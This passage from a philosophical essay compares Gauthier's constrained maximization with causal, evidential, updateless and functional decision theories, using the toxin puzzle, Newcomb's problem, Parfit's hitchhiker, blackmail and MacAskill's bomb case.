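A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight tonight if he believes then that you intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at discerning intentions, so you can't expect to fool him. You don't have to actually drink the toxin to get the money, and you will either have it or not eight hours before the time to drink.

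In the toxin puzzle, you face Ann's problem but have nobody's help to return. In the harvest story, some of the appeal of returning the help may come from sympathy for Ben or a sense of fair play. Nobody gains anything if you drink the toxin, so the puzzle is only about the intention. Kavka concluded that drinking couldn't be rational, and that a rational person who knows this can't form the intention and so can't get the money. Gauthier thinks that a rational person would form the intention, collect the million and drink.

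Gauthier compares this with precommitment, which means binding yourself now to an act you might later prefer not to do. Suppose just before midnight someone could tie you to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that will release the toxin at eight. If this would convince the scholar and you had no easier way to do so, a million dollars would be worth a bad night and a day's illness. But then, Gauthier says, it must be rational simply to decide to drink, which gets you the million without the bad night.

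Edward McClennen calls this kind of firmness resolute choice. A resolute person keeps to a plan because she adopted it, although nothing binds her to it and she would otherwise choose differently. Gauthier needs something like this for the prisoner's dilemma because, as Mintoff observes, the players have nothing like the rope and the strong sailors that kept Odysseus at the mast.

Resolve is cheaper than the couch, but the couch works even if drinking is irrational, because it leaves you no choice at eight. A resolute person wakes up with the million in the bank, free to pour the toxin away, and still needs a reason to drink it. The comparison supports the claim that you would do well to be resolute, which Kavka could accept, but it doesn't settle whether a resolute person acts rationally at eight o'clock. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects Gauthier's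 argument that drinking is rational because intending to drink was.

### When a threat has failed

Thinking about threats led Gauthier to change his mind. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he considered a country that can best prevent a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to retaliate. He argued that if it is rational to form this intention, it is also rational to act on it if the attack comes, even though retaliating would only make things worse. David Lewis, who discussed the same problem in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), found it paradoxical that it might be right to form the intention but wrong to act on it. Still, he didn't think that a rational intention made retaliation rational. Gauthier defended retaliation on the grounds that the policy's expected value had depended on the agent's willingness to "stick to her guns". Parfit responds, "So what?", since the policy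 has already failed and he sees no reason to remain faithful to it.

By 1994, Gauthier largely agreed. He had noticed that when a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it left her worse off. Ann learns no such thing when Ben turns up to help, because her assurance has worked as she intended.

Gauthier therefore proposed a test to apply when the time comes to act. Ann should compare how her life will go if she keeps her commitment with how it would have gone if she had made none. If keeping it is at least as good, she should keep it, even though breaking it would be better still. If keeping it is worse, she should disregard it and do whatever is now best for her. Gauthier first states the test more strictly, requiring that keeping the commitment leave the agent better off than having made none, but his fuller statement requires only that it leave her no worse off.

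The comparison is with making no commitment, not with making the best possible one. Suppose someone offers $100 for an object that is worth $100 to her, though she should have known that the seller would accept $50. She should still pay the $100, because people wouldn't deal with her if they knew she would go back on any offer she came to think excessive. But suppose someone promises to meet a friend, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. She would have done better to promise nothing, so she may break the promise if this would only slightly inconvenience the friend.

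Gauthier illustrates the failed threat with another farming story. Ann and Ben share a lane to the public road, and Ben's farm lies beyond hers. Ben plans to stop helping with the lane because he expects Ann to maintain it for her own use. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair, but he stops helping anyway. She would rather maintain the lane alone than have no lane.

| | Keeping the commitment | Never having made it | Breaking it now | What the agent should do |
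| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Harvest** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | Help Ben |
| **Toxin** | A million dollars and a day's illness | No money and no illness | A million dollars and no illness | Drink |
| **Failed threat** | No usable lane | Maintaining the lane alone | Maintaining the lane alone | Maintain the lane |

Since a rational Ann knows that she wouldn't carry out the threat, she can't sincerely make it.

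The 1994 account also deals with Eccentric Ed. On this account, an earlier step restricts a person's later choices only if she couldn't have taken it while intending to do otherwise. Ann couldn't have sincerely assured Ben while intending to stay at home. But you could press Ed's button while intending to keep your hair, so pressing it doesn't commit you to anything. For the same reason, taking the drug doesn't commit the man in Schelling's Case to burning his manuscripts. And people who never met Ed have made no commitment to keep. Gauthier avoids the most implausible results of his earlier view by relying on intentions that the agent actually formed instead of dispositions in general.

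### Bad luck and general policies

The test has a drawback when the value of an agreement depends on luck. In an example Gauthier gives with new payoffs, mutual help will be worth 8 to Ann with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and she gets 5 if Ben doesn't help her. If she promises to return his help whatever happens, she can expect 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the promise looks worth making. But if she is unlucky, keeping it will leave her with 0 instead of 5, and the test then allows her to break it.

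Ben can foresee this. He gets 10 if they both help, 0 if only he helps, and 9 if he doesn't help. If Ann will keep her promise only when she is lucky, helping is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he doesn't help. Ann gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4, and Ben gets 9 instead of 10.

Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to general policies as well as single commitments. If Ann makes many agreements like this one and always keeps them, she averages 6.4 instead of 5. Even when she keeps an unlucky promise, she can be better off than if she had never adopted the policy. Likewise, a firm could have reason to retaliate against a competitor's price cuts, even at a loss, if a policy of retaliating benefits the firm overall. But Gauthier thinks no policy could bring enough benefit to make up for carrying out what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who made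 it. He concluded that his earlier defence of deterrence had gone too far.

A version of Parfit's problem arises again with policies, though. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and this once saves his life. Now the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the second man would lose almost nothing by handing it over. Without his policy he would have died long ago, so ignoring the threat leaves him no worse off than if he had never adopted the policy. By Gauthier's test, he should therefore keep the coconut and die. Parfit aimed the example at an earlier version of Gauthier's view, but it seems just as damaging to this one.

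The 1994 paper also weakens Gauthier's main argument against the SM, which is that her way of deliberating defeats its own purpose because it loses her Ben's help. Gauthier accepts that this involves no contradiction. He also accepts that his own account sometimes leaves people worse off, since a rational person can't sincerely make an apocalyptic threat even when it would have saved her from serious misfortune. If an account of rationality can leave people worse off and still be correct, the SM's lost harvest can't show that her account is wrong. Gauthier can say only that his account does this less often.

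### Giving up maximization

In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), which looks back at *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier replaced constrained maximization with what he called Pareto optimization. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In a companion paper, *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that rational agents cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome instead of each choosing the best reply to what the others do. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected writings, Hurley quotes him as rejecting the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing".

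Pareto-optimality alone wouldn't require Ann to help Ben. If she stays at home, she gets 1 and he gets 0. This outcome is also Pareto-optimal, because nobody can improve Ben's position without worsening Ann's. Gauthier also requires that the plan be better for the participants than the outcome they would reach if each played a best reply, and that it be reasonably fair. Ben would get 1/3 by harvesting alone, so a plan that leaves him with 0 does not meet these requirements.

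Gauthier thus gives up the idea that a rational person begins as a maximizer and accepts constraints because they serve her better. Helping is now rational for Ann because it is her part in a fair plan that benefits both farmers, so she no longer needs to infer that it is rational from the benefits of being disposed to help. This avoids Kagan's objection. The man burning his manuscripts is also no longer a counterexample, because he isn't taking part in any such plan.

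Gauthier keeps much of the earlier theory. People still cooperate only if they expect others to, and they still don't need to care about one another. The rule of fairness has a new name, maximin proportionate gain, but it amounts to minimax relative concession, since a person receives whatever share of the possible gain she doesn't concede. Gauthier also keeps the hypothetical bargain. He argues that following its terms brings society as near as possible to a voluntary association, but an egoist may not care about that.

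The new theory is also less persuasive as a reply to the Foole. In 1986, Gauthier tried to show him that he would do better, by his own standards, to become a cooperator. In 2013, he argued that those standards are mistaken, because an interaction can't be fully rational if it leaves some people without benefits they could have had at no loss to the others. An SM can reply that she and Ben each chose rationally and that neither could have done better by choosing differently.

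Hurley describes another argument from Gauthier's late work, which compares morality with friendship. Only people who treat a friend's needs as reasons can have the benefits of friendship, and someone who helps friends only for personal gain isn't really a friend. Similarly, only people who treat a promise as a reason to act can have the benefits of a moral life. This convincingly explains why Ben would want Ann as a neighbour and why Ann might want to be that kind of person. But an SM could agree with all of it and still ask what reason Ann has to spend tomorrow in Ben's field.

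## Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker: updateless and functional decision theory

Ben helps Ann because he has worked out what she will do tomorrow. Newcomb's problem also involves a prediction of someone's choice, but there is no partner to cooperate with. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

A woman faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed. She can take both boxes or only B. A predictor has already studied her and left. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only B, and nothing otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

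An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If she takes only B, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, she can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only B.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one. Nothing the woman does now can fill or empty B. Whatever the chance p that it is full, she expects $1,000,000p from B alone and $1,000,000p + $1,000 from both, so she takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves B empty, so she usually gets only $1,000.

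David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma can be a Newcomb problem. Suppose each of two prisoners gets $1,000 for defecting and $1,000,000 if the other cooperates. Each then gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and her partner gets nothing. These are Newcomb's payoffs, with the other prisoner's cooperation in place of the full box. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, because the puzzle requires only that a choice be good evidence about something it can't affect. If two prisoners think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's.

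With these payoffs, even weak evidence can be enough, since cooperating is the better news whenever the two choices match more than 50.05% of the time. Lewis himself thought a rational person would defect, and would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Gauthier's condition is also easy to meet here. The experiments suggest that people are poor at judging strangers, with p/q at about 1.2, but a CM with that little skill would still do better than an SM once about one person in 200 was a CM.

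Gauthier discussed such predictors in *In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor* (1989). His 1986 and 1994 accounts of commitment seem to give different results for them. On the 1986 account, a CM restrains herself only to carry out a plan that benefits every participant. The predictor has nothing to gain, so she acts as an SM and takes both boxes. But suppose that, before the predictor studied her, she resolved to take only B. By the 1994 test she should keep her resolution, because she gets a million by keeping it and would have had $1,000 if she had never made it. Kavka's toxin puzzle is much the same, with drinking the toxin in place of leaving the $1,000.

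### The hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker case, the predictor does have something to gain. A woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine there. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. She values her life at $1,000,000.

If being left in the desert counts as $0 and the driver is right 99% of the time, a hitchhiker who will pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, while one who won't can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Being someone who will pay is better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

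A CDT agent who has reached the city doesn't pay, because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. If she understands herself, she knows in the desert that she won't pay, so she can't sincerely promise to, and the driver will probably leave her there. A CM pays for the same reason Ann helps Ben: the ride was part of a plan that benefited both parties, and the driver has done his part.

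An EDT agent doesn't pay either, although she would cooperate with a twin whose choice she didn't know, because her own cooperation would be evidence that the twin had cooperated too. At the cash machine she already knows that she is safe, so paying gives her no further evidence of safety and leaves her $1,000 poorer. For the same reason, she would defect if she already knew that her twin had cooperated.

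The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure as the hitchhiker's. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in B only if it predicts that the woman will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see both full would take both, so the predictor rarely puts the million in B for them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and suspect that the wording of the cases misleads people. Gauthier's theory offers a better defence of these choices. The driver takes part in a mutually beneficial plan and the predictor doesn't, so a CM pays the driver and takes both boxes.

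### Choosing a policy or the output of a procedure

In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the internet forum LessWrong in 2009, the hitchhiker pays because she decides using the probabilities she had before observing anything. Dai models an agent as a program that receives an input (what she observes) and returns an output (her act). An ordinary agent uses the input to rule out possibilities and then picks the best act for those that remain, whereas Dai's program keeps its original probabilities and picks the output for that input that would give the best average result across all possible worlds. In a 2010 revision, the program picks a whole policy at once, with an output for every input it might receive.

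At the cash machine, the UDT agent therefore still takes into account the possibility that the driver left her behind. She pays because a policy of paying has an expected value of $989,010, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing.

In a game known as counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid him $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, he asks for the $100. A UDT agent pays even after the coin lands tails, because before the toss the expected value of this policy was 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, she would not have to keep a single commitment to pay, because keeping it leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never made it. Ann was released from her unlucky promise on the same grounds.

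Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this procedure as a mathematical function from beliefs and aims to acts. A twin computes the same function, as two calculators do when given the same sum, and a good predictor has a model of it. When a CDT agent considers a different act, she imagines that act and its effects changing while everything else stays the same. An FDT agent imagines the function returning a different output, and with it a different choice by her twin and a different forecast by the predictor. At the cash machine, she reasons that if her function returned "don't pay", the driver would probably have left her in the desert.

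This differs from EDT because many things correlate with an agent's choice without depending on her decision procedure. Suppose there is a rumour that a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter only if the house is sound and she would pay $1,000 on getting the letter, or if it has termites and she wouldn't pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. If the chance of termites is t, people who would pay lose $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t) on average, while people who would refuse lose only $1,000,000t.

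FDT differs from CDT and EDT on blackmail. A blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless he pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT agents pay, which makes them worth blackmailing. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the demand, because agents who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. He refuses only if her predictions are accurate enough. If she mistakenly blackmails 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 he would pay her. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the FDT agent pays.

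A constrained maximizer pays the blackmailer too. The demand isn't a fair bargain under Gauthier's theory, and a constrained maximizer with no fair bargain to keep acts as a straightforward maximizer.

| | Twin | Closed boxes | Transparent boxes, both full | Hitchhiker, once safe | Blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CDT** | Defects | Takes both | Takes both | Doesn't pay | Pays |
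| **EDT** | Cooperates | Takes only B | Takes both | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| **CM (1986)** | Cooperates | Takes both | Takes both | Pays | Pays |
| **UDT and FDT** | Cooperates | Takes only B | Takes only B | Pays | Refuses |

### How close are these theories to Gauthier's?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of the FDT paper for a journal and later published his comments. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018), he says that FDT closely resembles both the proposal in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", and that the manuscript mentioned neither. The public version lists Gauthier's 1994 article and Dai's work among earlier explorations of similar ideas. It names James Joyce's work on CDT as an influence, but not Gauthier's. This documents a resemblance but is no evidence that UDT or FDT grew out of Gauthier's work.

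UDT and FDT also differ from Gauthier's theory. In 1986 he evaluated a person's lasting disposition, and in 1994 an intention she had actually formed, but UDT and FDT agents need neither. Suppose the driver found the hitchhiker unconscious and rescued her because he judged that she would pay. She made no commitment, so Gauthier's 1994 test does not apply, but a UDT or FDT agent still pays.

A CM also needs other people to see something of her disposition, whereas FDT twins can cooperate from separate rooms without observing each other. But an FDT agent's choice depends on how a prediction is made. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines two predictors who always make the same predictions, one by checking for a gene that correlates with taking both boxes and the other by simulating the agent. An FDT agent supposedly takes both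 boxes from the first predictor and one from the second, which seems absurd if the predictions never differ. A defender could reply that a simulation which always agrees with the gene test doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure either, so she should take both boxes each time. That removes the inconsistency but makes it hard to tell when a prediction depends on her procedure. The same difficulty arises when strangers judge each other by voice and expression. Gauthier avoids it, since p and q measure only how often people judge correctly.

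The two approaches also treat unconditional cooperators differently. A CM cooperates with them, but an FDT agent defects because their cooperation doesn't depend on what she does. In this respect she resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, though she may cooperate if someone else is predicting how she treats them.

Fairness is part of the definition of a CM but not of UDT or FDT. If the driver named a fixed price of $900,000, an FDT hitchhiker would pay it, since with a 99% accurate driver she gains at any price below about $989,900. If money measures both parties' gains and the driver's costs are negligible, minimax relative concession gives each half of the $1,000,000, so a CM would refuse to pay $900,000. An FDT agent might also refuse if the driver set his price by predicting what she would accept, but she would do so to get a lower price.

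### Does the agent who earns more reason better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on the environment and on how success is measured. Among people who are already facing blackmail, those who pay $1 to avoid ruin do better than those who refuse. If people can see a million dollars in a transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. FDT agents do better only if we also count how their way of choosing affects which situations they get into, as Gauthier did when he compared CMs with SMs. Even then, CDT agents would do better in an environment that punished FDT agents.

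Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a test is fair if it rewards people for what they do in the situation at hand, whatever procedure led them to do it, and that Newcomb's predictor meets this standard. Schwarz objects that a CDT agent can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because her payoff depends on the contents of a box she can't control. Neither side seems to have a neutral definition of fairness. The comparison can still help someone choose what kind of agent to be, but it doesn't settle which acts are rational, for the reason Parfit gave about the man who takes the drug.

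Schwarz also suggests a simpler way to get the same gains. A CDT agent who cares as much about her twin as about herself will cooperate, and one who is proud enough will refuse a blackmailer. For a world like ours, he would design a CDT agent who cares about others. She would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but such situations almost never arise.

Care and constraint have different effects, though. Suppose an agent adds her partner's payoff to her own, with the earlier payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If she knows that he will defect, cooperating gives a total of 1 and defecting gives 2/3, so she cooperates and he exploits her, whereas a CM would defect. The preference MacIntosh described, for cooperating with people who share that preference, avoids this problem and would give a CDT agent most of what a CM gets.

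In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He values existing even if miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having the child, he would probably never have been born. So he has the child and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place would not be. One commenter objected that if every generation reasons alike, the story leads to an endless regress of miserable fathers and can't be consistent. Schwarz replied that he had assumed only a significant probability that the father would have chosen differently. Gauthier's theory doesn't have this problem, because a man's disposition can't affect whether he was born.

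Schwarz's more basic objection is that an FDT agent must suppose something mathematically impossible. If her function returns "take only B", then "it returns 'take both'" is mathematically false, just as a wrong sum is, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no full account of such suppositions, but note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is false but possible. This would bring FDT closer to Gauthier's view, because the agent would then be evaluating her own disposition.

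### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised the best-known counterexample to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that the woman would take Right. If the predictor had predicted Left, she would have left it empty.

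An FDT agent takes Left, even though she can see the bomb there and could live by paying $100 to take Right. Judged from before the prediction, a policy of taking Right costs a certain $100, while a policy of taking Left carries one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death. Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to her. Gauthier's 1994 test counts against Left, because without a commitment she would have lost only $100. But if a general policy of such commitments had once saved her life, the test could lead her to take Left and burn, as it led the man on Parfit's island to his death over a coconut.

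Some defenders reply that the woman can't be sure she isn't the predictor's simulation, in which case choosing Left would save the real person $100. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about the real person anyway. The first answer is weak, because if the woman could tell that she wasn't the simulation, she might choose differently from it, which would make the predictor less reliable. The second is stronger, because it means the reply works only for people who care about their copies, while the aim was to show that Left is rational whatever one cares about.

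Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT may describe useful dispositions without describing rational acts. Elias Schmied suggests a similar compromise in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026). Everyone agrees that precommitting can be beneficial, so Schmied proposes a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who makes this commitment pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes Left, out of loyalty to her past self. She can still accept that CDT or EDT is right about which act is rational. Schmied offers this mainly to persuade sceptics and personally thinks the original theories are closer to the truth.

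A commenter who appears to be Dai objected that this gives up too much. The project aimed to find an account on which people should simply do what is rational, but Schmied asks them to force their future selves to be irrational. Gauthier also wanted such an account. If he had said only that Ann should make herself return the help, rationally or not, he could have avoided most of Parfit's objections, but he would have had no answer to a straightforward maximizer who asks why she should help now.

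### Which earlier standpoint?

A theory that requires people to act as they would have chosen earlier must also specify how much earlier. Ann and the conscious hitchhiker are easy cases, because each was once in a position to want to be someone who would repay. A woman who first hears of the coin game after the coin has landed tails was never in that position. A UDT agent ignores what she has learned since some starting point, and her choice can depend on which starting point is used.

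The case of Big and Little shows how much this matters. Suppose Big asks what he would have chosen before he knew which of the two men he would be. If both give, he gets two happy days whichever man he is. If Big burns Little, he has an even chance of three happy days or being burned, which is worth at most 1.5 happy days on average. He would therefore choose the fair exchange, and Little would be safe. But Gauthier's bargainers know their natural abilities, so Big bargains knowing he is Big and has no reason to spare Little.

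Gauthier's hypothetical bargain therefore raises the same question as UDT's starting point. One of his critics asks why people should keep to terms they would have reached in a situation they were never in. Although they would have gained by committing themselves there, Big already knows that he is Big and gains nothing by doing so now. The 1994 test avoids the question by counting only commitments that people have actually made, but it gives Big no reason to spare Little, to whom he has promised nothing.
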